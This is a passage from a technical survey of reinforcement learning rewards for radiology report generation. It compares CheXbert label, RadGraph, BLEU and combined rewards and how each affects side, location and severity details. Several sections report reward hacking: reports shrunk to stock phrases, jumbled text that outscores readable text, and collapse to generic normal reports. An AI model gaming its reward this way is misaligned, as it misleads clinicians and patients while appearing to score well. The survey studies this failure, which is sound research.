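A small $\beta$ does little to stop the model from dropping details. The SFT model in the table omits the side in 30% of the reports that mention the effusion. A model that always omitted it would incur a penalty of $\beta \ln(1/0.3)$, or about $1.2\beta$, which is 0.012 at the value of 0.01 that Gundersen and colleagues used. Training would favor omission if it raised the average reward by more than that, as it might if CheXbert labels the shorter phrase more reliably. The calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which would often make the penalty even weaker relative to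 the reward.

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. They argue that the penalty is meant to keep a model near the texts on which a learned reward is accurate, and that a fixed rule for checking mathematical answers isn't limited to such texts. This argument doesn't apply to CheXbert, because it is a trained classifier and can fail on unfamiliar wording.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), most papers keep a KL penalty, while some methods drop all regularization. The survey also describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training because the accumulated penalty otherwise stalls progress. After each replacement, the penalty keeps the model's wording close to that of the new copy, so any detail that training has already removed would also be missing from the reference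 model.

### More findings, more unchecked details

Presence-level rewards encourage a generator to mention more findings. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, recall, the share of the reference's findings that a report mentions, rose from 0.386 to 0.614. Each added finding brings details of side, location or severity that the reward doesn't score, so attribute errors can increase even if the generator describes each finding as accurately as before.

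The findings that a model mentions only after reinforcement learning are probably the harder ones, though this is a conjecture. Suppose an SFT model mentions 40 of 100 effusions and gives the correct side for 32. After reinforcement learning, it mentions 60. It describes the original 40 as before and gives the correct side for 12 of the 20 new ones.

| | SFT model | After reinforcement learning |
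|---|---|---|
| Effusions mentioned | 40 | 60 |
| Correct side | 32 | 44 |
| Side wrong or omitted | 8 | 16 |
| Share with the correct side | 80% | 73% |

The share of correct sides falls and the number of errors doubles, yet the reports contain 12 more correct sides than before. To find out whether training made the model worse at reporting attributes, researchers would have to compare the two models on the findings that both mention.

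### RadGraph F1 and the half-of-F1 rule

RadGraph rewards depend on attribute words, so neither proof that attributes survive training applies to them. Training on these rewards encourages a model either to include attributes or to omit them, and the F1 formula shows which.

As the previous section showed, an item is worth adding only if its chance of matching the reference exceeds half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove more generally that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets the highest F1 by including every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5.

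The next table applies the rule to a model that can't determine an attribute from the image and guesses at random. It assumes that the reference gives the attribute and that the options are equally likely.

| Attribute | Chance that a guess matches | At an F1 of 0.86 (threshold 0.43) | At an F1 of 0.25 (threshold 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side (left, right) | 0.50 | guessing pays | guessing pays |
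| Severity (small, moderate, large) | 0.33 | omitting pays | guessing pays |

At an F1 of 0.86, the rule predicts that a model will always state a side, but will state a severity only when the image makes one grade more than 43% likely. At an F1 of 0.25, it predicts that the model will guess at both. The lower F1 is closer to scores in practice. Gundersen and colleagues measured a RadGraph F1 of 0.19 for their SFT model and up to 0.26 after reinforcement learning. At such scores, the rule predicts more wrong attributes than missing ones.

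The threshold also depends on the rest of the report. A model that gives "moderate" a 30% chance should include that word in an otherwise poor report and omit it from an otherwise good one. Guesses would therefore be most common on the images that the model reads worst.

Stating both sides can score higher than guessing one. Against the reference "moderate right pleural effusion", a guessed side averages 0.875, but "moderate right and left pleural effusion" scores 0.89 because four of its five items match, even though it invents a second effusion. These scores are illustrative calculations from the definitions. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information about a label maximizes F1 by predicting that label for every example. In a case study of 26,853 subject labels for medical articles, they show that this can lead to frequent predictions of rare labels, which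 they call "far from desirable".

Uncertainty about the finding itself, by contrast, favors leaving out details. Under the full-relation reward, the item that links "right" to "pleural" can match only if the reference also mentions the pleura. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reference describes a pleural effusion on one side, and it doesn't otherwise mention the pleura. At an F1 of 0.25, the words "pleural effusion" are worth adding because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.125. A guessed side has only a 10% chance of matching, so it isn't worth adding. The rule thus predicts that reports will include guessed details for likely findings but omit them for doubtful ones.

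The rule is proved for scores, but the claim that training will lead a generator to follow it is a conjecture, because it requires the model's probabilities to be accurate and the algorithm to find the best policy. The very short reports that Gundersen and colleagues got from a RadGraph F1 reward are hard to reconcile with this conjecture. At their starting score of 0.19, deleting a word should have raised the expected reward only if the word had less than about a one-in-ten chance of matching.

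## What happens to reports when finding labels are the reward?

In the experiments described here, models trained with finding-label rewards got better at naming findings. The effect on their wording depended on what else the reward included. Much less is known about the effect on side, location and severity, because researchers mostly scored the labels and the overall similarity of the text.

The idea is older than GRPO. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019), Guanxiong Liu and colleagues combined a reward for text similarity with one for matching finding labels. The labels came from the CheXpert labeler, a rule-based forerunner of CheXbert. More recent systems still compare labels but use newer labelers, larger generators and different training algorithms.

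### Better findings, different wording

Lu and colleagues report the effect of a label-only reward most directly. Their system, DEER, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general image-and-text model with about three billion parameters. After SFT on MIMIC-CXR, the model writes eight reports for each image, and each report's reward is its CheXbert F1. A second training phase adds BLEU-2, which counts shared words and pairs of adjacent words, to the reward at a quarter of the weight.

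| Training | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label reward only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label and BLEU-2 rewards from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label reward first, BLEU-2 added later | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The label-only reward raised F1 by a third, mostly because the reports mentioned more of the findings in the reference reports. It also halved BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words. Adding BLEU-2 in the second phase brought BLEU-4 back to slightly above its starting value without lowering F1. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether the side, location or severity of findings changed.

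The three reinforcement learning rows come from DEER, a modified version of GRPO. DEER trains on a fifth of the available data, favoring images for which the SFT model's sampled reports disagree about the findings. It also gives some words more weight than others, as described below.

The starting model was also weak. During SFT, Lu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the image encoder and the layer connecting the two. The language model's parameters first changed during reinforcement learning, so it had less opportunity to learn how radiologists phrase details than it would have had with full fine-tuning. The best SFT-only system in their comparison has an F1 of 0.505, close to DEER's 0.516. A better-trained starting model might gain less from the label reward, and its wording might change by a different amount.

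In *CLARIFID*, Lee, Yoon and Lim (2025) found a smaller shift in the same direction. Many radiology reports have a Findings section, which describes the image in detail, and an Impression section, which summarizes the conclusions. Lee and colleagues trained a generator with PPO and rewarded only the CheXbert F1 of the Impression. This raised the F1 from 0.416 to 0.479 for the Impression and from 0.493 to 0.507 for the Findings, while BLEU-4 fell from 0.062 to 0.053. They used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 to preserve fluency, but it didn't fully prevent the wording from moving away from the reference reports.

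BLEU can also rise under a reward that consists mostly of labels. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, built a generator with a setting, $\lambda$, that lets the user favor precision or recall. Its reward is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{text}} + 0.9\,\big[\lambda\,R_{\text{precision}} + (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{recall}}\big]$$

where the precision and recall terms come from CheXbert labels and the text term combines BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which all measure similarity to the reference wording. During training, $\lambda$ takes random values, and the decoder receives the same value as an input. A user can then set it high to avoid false findings or low to avoid missing real ones.

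At $\lambda = 0.3$, which gave the best F1, the full method reached an F1 of 0.571 and a BLEU-4 of 0.159. A version with neither the label reward nor the comparison of reports within a group scored 0.342 and 0.120. Adding the group comparison alone raised BLEU-4 to 0.153, which was most of the gain. Adding the label reward as well raised recall from 0.396 to 0.656, lowered precision from 0.546 to 0.505 and left the text scores almost unchanged.

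So a label reward does not have to pull the wording away from the reference, even when it carries nine-tenths of the weight, as long as another term rewards similar text. However, Chen, Jin and colleagues removed repeated sentences and sentences of fewer than three words from the generated reports, which may have hidden some flaws in the raw output. They did not measure attributes either.

### Why a lower BLEU score isn't proof of lost details

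BLEU measures how closely a report's wording matches the reference, and wording can change without any loss of information. The drop from 0.094 to 0.046 therefore does not by itself show that the reports lost their details.

Counting the four-word sequences that a phrase shares with the reference can rank a false phrase above a true one. If the reference is "there is a moderate right pleural effusion", the phrase "moderate pleural effusion on the right" gives the same finding, side and severity but shares no four-word sequence with it. "There is a moderate left pleural effusion" gets the side wrong but shares "there is a moderate".

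Most words in a report also have little to do with the attributes of abnormal findings. Lu and colleagues observe that most tokens in radiology reports belong to template-like text, such as stock sentences about normal anatomy. A model could lose many four-word matches on every report by rewording the statement that the heart is normal, whereas omitting the side of an effusion loses only a few, and only on reports that mention one.

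DEER's results on a second dataset show how strongly BLEU depends on the style of the references. Lu and colleagues trained the model on MIMIC-CXR and tested it, without further training, on IU X-Ray, a smaller public collection. Its BLEU-4 was higher on IU X-Ray than on MIMIC-CXR (0.119 compared with 0.097), but its CheXbert F1 was much lower (0.230 compared with 0.516). F1 depends partly on how common each finding is in the dataset, but the higher BLEU is still little evidence that the model described disease better on IU X-Ray.

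BLEU-2 rewards any matching word, including "right" and "moderate", so DEER's second phase gives the model some incentive to state attributes correctly. It gives an equal incentive to restore "there is no", which is far more common. Either change, or both, could explain why BLEU-2 returned to 0.097.

### Extra weight for the words that determine the label

GRPO normally gives every token in a report the same advantage. Lu and colleagues argue that this dilutes the training signal, because words such as "There is" receive as much credit as "effusion". They therefore multiply the report's advantage by a separate weight for each token.

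The weights come from CheXbert. For each generated report, Lu and colleagues add up CheXbert's scores for the findings that are positive in the reference. They then calculate how strongly this sum would respond to a small change in each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in CheXbert. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = 1 + \beta s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the strength of the response and $\beta$, which here has nothing to do with the KL penalty, is 1.

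In the masking test described in the previous section, hiding the tokens these weights ranked highest changed the labels about twice as often as hiding random tokens. The F1 after masking, which appears to compare the labels with those of the unmasked report, was 0.83 for the highest-weighted tokens and 0.93 for random ones. This is good evidence that the weights identify words that affect CheXbert's output, but not that a clinician would consider the same words important.

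The weighting probably gives little extra weight to words for side, such as "right" in "moderate right pleural effusion", because CheXbert's labels ignore side. For illustration, suppose the four words in that phrase have weights of 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. "Right" then gets 18% of the total weight, down from 25% under plain GRPO. The weights of severity words such as "trace" are harder to predict because these words may affect the label.

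But giving "right" a larger weight would not have taught the model which side the effusion is on. The weight multiplies an advantage that depends on the findings, so if a report had the correct findings but the wrong side, a larger weight would reinforce the error more strongly. More seriously, the weights influence the choice between words. If a model can continue "there is a" with either "small" or "pleural", and "pleural" has the higher weight, the update favors skipping "small" in reports with above-average rewards. In reports with below-average rewards, it does the opposite. Nobody has measured the net effect on attributes.

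Lu and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one report but rare in the other reports on the same image. They expect these words to include locations and severity descriptors. However, if seven reports put an effusion on the right and one puts it on the left, TF-IDF gives the most weight to "left", whichever side is correct. On the full training data, this version scored 0.511 for CheXbert F1 and 0.124 for BLEU-4, almost the same as the CheXbert-based version. Masking the words with the highest TF-IDF weights changed the labels in 25.6% of cases, less often than masking those with the highest CheXbert-based weights.

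If CheXbert-based weighting caused the model to neglect attributes, RadGraph F1 might fall, because it counts attribute words. GREEN might fall too, because it uses a language model to identify clinically significant errors in a report, including errors of location and severity. The results are mixed.

| Method | Share of training data | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
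| Plain GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.089 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Plain GRPO | 100% | 0.507 | 0.074 | 0.246 | 0.261 |
| CheXbert-based weighting | 20% | 0.516 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.258 |
| CheXbert-based weighting | 100% | 0.516 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.311 |

With the full training data, the weighted model did better than plain GRPO on both RadGraph F1 and GREEN. This counts against the worry that weighting removes details. With a fifth of the data, the weighted model did worse on both, although that comparison also involves DEER's image selection.

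With five times as much data, plain GRPO's CheXbert F1 rose slightly while its BLEU-4, RadGraph F1 and GREEN all fell, as one would expect if training on labels gradually made reports less detailed. The weighted model instead improved greatly on those three metrics, with no change in CheXbert F1. Lu and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

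Lu and colleagues also give no RadGraph F1 or GREEN score for the model before reinforcement learning, which would be the most useful comparison here. A rough substitute is EKAGen, a different generator that uses no reinforcement learning. In their reproduction, EKAGen scored 0.397 for CheXbert F1, 0.246 for RadGraph F1 and 0.282 for GREEN. Plain GRPO on the full data scored higher for CheXbert F1, at 0.507, but the same for RadGraph F1 and lower for GREEN.

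RadGraph F1 counts the words that name findings, so such a large gain in labels should have raised it unless something else in the reports was worse. Poorer attributes could explain this, but so could unfamiliar phrasing or differences between the two generators unrelated to the reward.

### Keeping reports long

A report can earn a perfect label reward with very few words. "Pleural effusion. Atelectasis." would be enough if the reference contains only those two findings. Some developers guard against short reports by controlling length separately, which leaves more room for details but doesn't reward them.

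Lee and colleagues control report length during generation, after training. Their model places a marker between sentences in the Findings section. The program keeps the model from starting the Impression until it has produced a set number of markers, ten in the final system, and then starts the Impression at once. It generates eight complete reports this way, scores them with the value network that PPO trains to predict the reward, and keeps the one with the highest score.

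Reinforcement learning lowered BLEU-1, which counts single shared words, from 0.276 to 0.234. Forcing the length then raised it to 0.329 and the Findings F1 from 0.507 to 0.525. Since BLEU penalizes reports that are shorter than their references, this suggests that the label reward had shortened the reports, though a direct word count would be better evidence. The label score also depended heavily on the number of sentences. The Findings F1 was 0.265 with only two markers, and using more than ten brought little or no improvement.

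A minimum number of sentences doesn't guarantee any particular detail, because "the bones are intact" counts as much as a sentence that locates a consolidation. The reward doesn't depend on the Findings section, where a report gives most of its detail. Lee and colleagues hoped that rewarding correct conclusions would also improve the observations that lead to them, much as rewarding correct answers can improve a language model's reasoning.

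Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this at the level of findings. After reinforcement learning, 61.6% of the positive findings in the Impression also appeared in the Findings section, up from 50.8% before and higher than the 56.9% in the radiologists' own reports. But this measure also uses CheXbert labels, so a report that describes an effusion on the right in the Findings and on the left in the Impression would count as consistent. They did not measure attributes, and no radiologists reviewed the reports. They acknowledge that focusing on the accuracy of the Impression can make the language less varied.

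Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, build length into the reward itself. Their model writes reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen, and after each report it adds a list of findings in an answer block that a program can read. The reward for GRPO is

$$R = 2.0\,r_{\text{set}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{struct}} + r_{\text{len}}$$

The first term is the F1 score between the findings listed in the answer block and those in the reference list, with 30 possible findings for the chest and 29 for the abdomen. The second checks that the report has the required headings in the right order, text in each section and an Impression formatted as a list. The third is zero for outputs of 180 to 900 tokens and negative outside that range. For example, an output of 90 tokens loses 0.5.

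This reward does not compare the prose with the radiologist's report. If the prose puts an effusion on the wrong side but the answer block correctly lists "pleural effusion", the report can earn the maximum of 2.5. It could also earn the maximum if the prose never mentioned the effusion.

In practice, the prose conveys the findings fairly well. On CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, the model's average F1 across 18 abnormalities was 0.614 when it answered a question about each one and 0.592 when the labels came from its reports. One likely reason is that the model writes the report before the list, so the list can depend on what the report has already mentioned. Training can therefore indirectly improve the findings in the prose, but there is no comparable way for it to improve the side or severity, because the list contains neither.

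Before reinforcement learning, Myronenko and colleagues included questions about the location, side and severity of findings in the SFT data, using only answers that the source report clearly supported. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so its objective had no term to preserve what the model had learned from those questions. However, they divided the advantages by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. This reduces the risk of accidental changes because it avoids magnifying tiny differences between reports on the same scan.

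Myronenko and colleagues' main results cover finding labels, RadGraph F1 and radiologists' ratings, none of which measures side, location or severity separately. Researchers could already test these attributes by putting held-out versions of the attribute questions to the model before and after GRPO. They could also test location with RAD-ChestCT, one of the test datasets, whose labels link 84 abnormalities to 52 locations. Myronenko and colleagues used it to score 16 abnormalities without their locations.

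### Precise locations that earn no reward

A reward can ignore details even after they have been extracted from a report. In *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4.1 breaks each generated report into short facts, such as "linear atelectasis at the left base". A language model then checks which of 14 finding labels those facts support, and the reward compares those labels with the reference labels. The extracted fact includes "linear" and "at the left base", but the reward would be the same if the fact were simply "atelectasis".

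The reward is a version of F1 that can put more weight on recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and a $\beta$ above 1 makes missed findings more costly than false ones. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on only 1,000 examinations, without SFT. They combined GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the radiologist's report more probable relative to the model's own attempts. DPO matters most when all the sampled reports earn zero reward, since GRPO then has nothing to learn from. It is also the only part of the training that favors the radiologist's wording of attributes, and it never has more than 15% of the weight in the training objective.

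On CheXpert Plus, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from Stanford, the model achieved an F1 of 0.341, slightly above the 0.335 of the best earlier system, which had trained on 1.27 million samples. Its recall was high at 0.832, but its precision was only 0.237. On average across the 14 labels, roughly three of every four findings the model reported were absent from the reference. Chen, Yu and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that a missed abnormality is usually more harmful than a false alarm that a radiologist can remove. But false alarms also add attribute errors, because any side or severity the model gives for a nonexistent finding is false too.

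They did not measure attributes, but they published three generated reports next to their references. The following comparisons come from two of them.

| Reference | Generated report | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| large consolidation in the right middle lobe | opacities in the right mid and left lobes, limited in extent | lung opacity, consolidation, pneumonia |
| small calcified granuloma in the left upper lobe | nodular lesions on both sides | lung lesion |
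| opacity in the left lower lobe | patchy left perihilar opacity | lung opacity, consolidation, pneumonia |
| blunted left costophrenic angle, possibly a small effusion | small pleural effusion | pleural effusion |

The first two rows come from the same report. It matched all five of the reference's labels and added one false finding, a pleural effusion, for an F1 of 0.91. It also placed a consolidation in both lungs where the reference had it in only one, and wrote "limited in extent" where the reference had "large", but neither error affected the score.

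Chen, Yu and colleagues present the "left perihilar opacity" as an example of anatomical precision and conclude that the model assigns findings to the correct lung regions. The reference supports "left" but not "perihilar", which means around the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. The radiologist placed the opacity in the lower lobe. The generated report also omits the side of the effusion and includes a heart measurement of 55–57 mm that isn't in the reference.

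These examples illustrate what a label reward permits, but they can't show that the reward caused the errors. Chen, Yu and colleagues selected them, and there are no reports on the same images from before training to compare them with.

The two examples that Chen, Jin and colleagues published include a baseline model, which helps show whether an omission is new. In the first, the radiologist described overinflated lungs with signs of emphysema in the upper lobes. The new model, trained with the label reward, reported the overinflation but omitted the emphysema and its location. The baseline had missed both findings, so this omission was not a new loss. In the second, the radiologist reported an enlarged heart, which the baseline called "borderline" in size and the new model called "enlarged". The new model was closer to the radiologist on severity, probably because an enlarged heart has its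 own CheXbert label. Both models left out an old deformity of the left collarbone.

Chen, Yu and colleagues recognize the gap in their reward. They plan to extend the reward to check location, side, size or severity, and change over time, so that these attributes agree more closely with the reference report.

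## What happens when RadGraph or a combined metric is the reward?

A RadGraph reward depends on the words for side, location and severity, so it should protect those words better than a finding-label reward does. In the most direct published test, however, the reports shrank to less than half their length and became worse at naming findings. Rewards that combine RadGraph with measures of text similarity have done much better, but researchers again relied mainly on overall scores, which rarely show whether a report lost a whole finding or only its details.

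### Early rewards based on clinical terms

In 2021, Miura and colleagues trained report generators on two new rewards, which they combined with BERTScore. One compared the clinical terms in the generated report with those in the reference. The other also checked that the two reports used the shared terms consistently, using natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another.

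A year later, Delbrouck and colleagues reported better factual scores with their RadGraph rewards. But BERTScore had equal weight in training, so their results don't show what a generator learns from RadGraph alone.

Early evidence also suggested that RadGraph might not be the best reward even for naming findings. In 2023, Nicolson and colleagues rewarded a model for generating reports similar in meaning to the reference reports. It reached a higher CheXbert F1 than a model trained with a RadGraph reward.

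### One model trained on four rewards

Gundersen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, training the same SFT model, RadVLM, with each of four rewards: RadCliQ, BERTScore, full-relation RadGraph F1 and GLEU. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share and takes the lower of precision and recall. The test set pairs single frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with the Findings section of the report, with references to earlier examinations removed.

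In the table, length is the average number of characters. Lower is better for RadCliQ, and higher is better for the other scores, which run up to 100.

| Reward | Length | CheXbert F1 (micro) | CheXbert F1 (macro) | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GREEN | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 207 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 0.86 |
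| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 0.93 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 1.20 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 0.92 |

Training on RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU improved every score. Training on RadGraph F1 made the reports 55% shorter and worsened every score except RadGraph F1, which rose by only 1.1 points. The other three rewards all raised RadGraph F1 by more, including GLEU, which only counts matching words.

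Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking in the short reports. The table may understate how much the reward rose, because they trained on the full-relation version of RadGraph F1 but report a partial version. They also give only one result for each reward. Chance could explain the small differences between RadCliQ and GLEU, but it is unlikely to explain a 15-point drop in CheXbert F1.

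### What did the short reports leave out?

The average report lost 114 characters. The words "moderate right" and the space after them take up 15 characters, so dropping them from three findings would remove only 45. The model almost certainly dropped whole statements as well.

The lower label scores support the same conclusion. Omitting "no pneumothorax" should not change CheXbert F1, so the 15-point fall means the reports missed more of the findings in the references, added more false ones, or both. Because the reports are so short, missed findings are the more likely explanation.

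A report that omits an effusion also omits the effusion's side and size, so the short reports very probably contained fewer correct attributes in total. It is unknown whether the model also dropped details from the findings it still mentioned, because Gundersen and colleagues didn't count attributes.

The model may have learned to write little except stock phrases. "Heart size is normal. Lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." has 75 characters, and such statements are common enough that their words and relations should often match the reference completely. This conjecture would help explain why the reports are short even though, at the average score, the half-of-F1 rule favors keeping most words. If a few stock phrases earn an expected F1 of 0.6 on an image, any further item needs a 30% chance of matching to be worth adding, and the side of a doubtful effusion may not have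 that.

The RadCliQ reward also shortened RadVLM's reports by 17%, while all the scores improved. Gundersen and colleagues saw a similar change when they applied this reward to Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model without radiology SFT. Its reports started long and became shorter within a few steps, which they attribute to RadCliQ discouraging unwanted statements. If RadVLM dropped mostly false statements, its shorter reports are better. However, the 36 characters it lost could also hold two phrases like "moderate right". The higher RadGraph F1 doesn't rule out the loss of such phrases, because that score also rises when a report drops false words.

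### Nonsense that outscores a readable report

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a different failure, which it calls reward inversion. It compares two candidate reports for a normal chest X-ray, one readable and correct, the other a jumble of repeated words that begins "lungs lungs clear clear". The jumble gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.75 and the readable report only 0.50.

The readable report loses points because it has "cardiac silhouette" where the reference has "heart size", and "osseous" where the reference has "bony", and RadGraph F1 treats these as different words. The jumble copies the reference's terms, and its repetitions do not lower its score if the score counts each word only once. BLEU ranks the two reports correctly, at 0.167 for the readable one and 0.029 for the jumble.

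This shows that the score has a loophole, but Guo and colleagues' own model didn't learn to exploit it. With RadGraph F1 as the reward, BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, and the F1 for finding labels rose from 0.474 to 0.480. BLEU-4 would have fallen if the model had learned to write jumbled words. The RadGraph reward was less useful than a BLEU-4 reward, which raised BLEU-4 to 0.143 and the label F1 to 0.506.

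Several differences could explain why this model kept its findings when RadVLM lost so many.

- Its prompt lists the findings that a separate image classifier has predicted. The classifier doesn't change during reinforcement learning, so the generator always receives a reminder of what to mention.
- Guo and colleagues' method varies the strength of the KL penalty from report to report. It also returns at intervals to the version of the model that scored best on validation data, which would undo a collapse. This explanation applies only if they used the full method in the RadGraph run.
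- They don't specify which version of RadGraph F1 they used, and the full-relation version is the strictest.

Finding labels were a worse reward than RadGraph in these experiments. Training on the F1 of labels from the CheXpert labeler consistently collapsed early. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of label scores among reports on the same image. That explanation is incomplete, because their algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread doesn't by itself produce larger updates. Label rewards don't always cause collapse, since Lu and colleagues also trained on label F1 alone and saw none.

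In two of Guo and colleagues' published examples, an attribute improved after training on BLEU-4. In one, the SFT model placed a consolidation in the left lower lobe, and the final model placed it in the right lower lung, matching the reference. In the other, the SFT model called an enlarged heart "moderate" in size, and the final model correctly called it "mildly" enlarged. These corrections are encouraging because BLEU-4 rewards attribute words only as part of matching text. But they are selected cases, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often training made a correct side or severity wrong.

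### Retreating to a normal report

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way for a model to earn reward without using the image. Normal chest X-rays greatly outnumber abnormal ones, so a generic report of no abnormality often scores well. A model that writes this report for every patient never gives a side or severity.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the unweighted sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore. RaTEScore compares clinical terms much as RadGraph does, but uses vectors to recognize different words with similar meanings. The table gives some of their results on MIMIC-CXR.

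| Training | CheXbert F1 (micro) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.514 | 0.294 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.268 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| SFT, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.284 | 0.383 |

Without SFT, the model often wrote generic "no finding" statements. Such reports earn nearly equal rewards, so GRPO has little to learn from. Starting from an SFT model prevented this collapse, but ordinary GRPO still left the label score lower than SFT alone did. Dr. GRPO, which omits the divisions by length and standard deviation, raised the label score with the same reward, so the effect of a combined reward can depend on the algorithm.

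Results on IU X-Ray show that a score can hide this failure. The SFT model had a CheXbert F1 of zero on the five common findings, so it never reported any of them correctly, but it still scored 0.30 on RadGraph F1 and 0.58 on GREEN. Its macro F1 over all 14 labels was 0.05, which is what a model would get by scoring 0.70 on "No Finding" and zero on everything else.

Zhang and colleagues also tested different rewards on IU X-Ray. When they trained on only RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, the macro F1 for labels fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert F1 to the reward raised it to 6.1%, with only small losses on the other scores. This agrees with the RadVLM result that rewarding clinical terms doesn't guarantee correct findings. But the evidence is weak, because macro F1 is an average over 14 labels, and a fall of 24 points on a single label could account for the whole 1.7-point drop.

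### Correcting reports during training

EditGRPO, the method in the last row of the table, addresses the collapse by editing the model's reports before scoring them. For each examination, the model writes five reports, and a program makes an edited copy of each. The program compares the clinical terms in the report with those in the reference, and may then replace a sentence that conflicts with the reference, delete one that the reference doesn't support or add one that the report lacks. Training adds the edited copies to the group, so the model learns from the differences between each report and its edited copy.

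This could help with attributes, because the inserted sentences come from the radiologist and include side and severity. An edited report can therefore supply a correct detail that the model would never have written.

But the program checks only whether a term is present or absent and whether the two reports contain similar terms. It counts terms as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. "Left effusion" may be so similar to "right effusion" that the program doesn't correct it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their editing may handle nuances of severity poorly.

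EditGRPO raised CheXbert F1 from 0.514 to 0.559 but lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.294 to 0.284. The drop in RadGraph F1 was not statistically significant. On ReXGradient, a collection of chest X-rays from many US sites, the F1 for the five common findings rose from 0.227 to 0.287, while RadGraph F1 fell from 0.329 to 0.299.

The scores might look like this if the model had lost attribute words while gaining findings. Zhang and colleagues explain them differently, saying that RadGraph F1 depends on exact wording, which SFT teaches. GREEN partly supports their explanation, since it also counts errors of location and severity and it rose on both datasets. But GREEN gives credit for every matched finding too, so a gain in findings could hide a loss of details.

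On a third dataset, PadChest-GR, label scores and RadGraph F1 diverge even more. Those results are unreliable because the same row of figures appears in two tables for models trained differently.

### Combining several scores

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, built a combined reward in two steps. Their model, UniRG-CXR, starts from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and first goes through SFT on four public datasets. The reward in the first step of reinforcement learning is

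$$R_1 = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{SembScore} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}$$

where SembScore is the similarity between the CheXbert label vectors of the two reports, and the weights come from RadCliQ. The second step adds a term from CheXprompt, which uses a language model to count the clinical errors in a report. This term equals 1 divided by the number of errors plus 1, and it has a weight of 0.5.

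CheXprompt could penalize a wrong side more than RadGraph F1 does, because a wrong side counts as much as any other error if the language model detects it. However, the gain from correcting an error depends on how many errors the report has. Going from one error to none raises the term from 0.5 to 1, but going from five to four raises it only from 0.17 to 0.20. Correcting the side therefore raises the reward most in reports with few or no other errors.

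Liu and colleagues tested parts of this recipe by removing them and measured the result with the inverse of RadCliQ, for which higher is better.

| Steps | Reward | KL penalty | Drop from the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | single score | no | 11.4% |
| one | combined | no | 4.9% |
| two | combined | no | 2.4% |

The combined reward did better than a single score under otherwise similar conditions, but this isn't an independent test because the reward includes three of RadCliQ's components. A fairer test is the number of clinical errors on 1,024 validation examinations, as measured by CheXprompt. This number fell steadily during training when CheXprompt was part of the reward, but fluctuated without consistently falling when it wasn't. The RadCliQ components alone therefore gave little sign of reducing clinical errors. Because CheXprompt was both part of the reward and the measure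 of errors, this result needs support from radiologists.

Four radiologists reviewed UniRG-CXR's reports and found an average of 0.875 clinically significant omissions and 0.292 clinically significant false statements per report. Both averages were lower than those for GPT-5 and two specialized medical models. The radiologists didn't review reports from the same model before reinforcement learning, so their counts can't show what the reward changed. They also didn't count missing attributes separately from missing findings.

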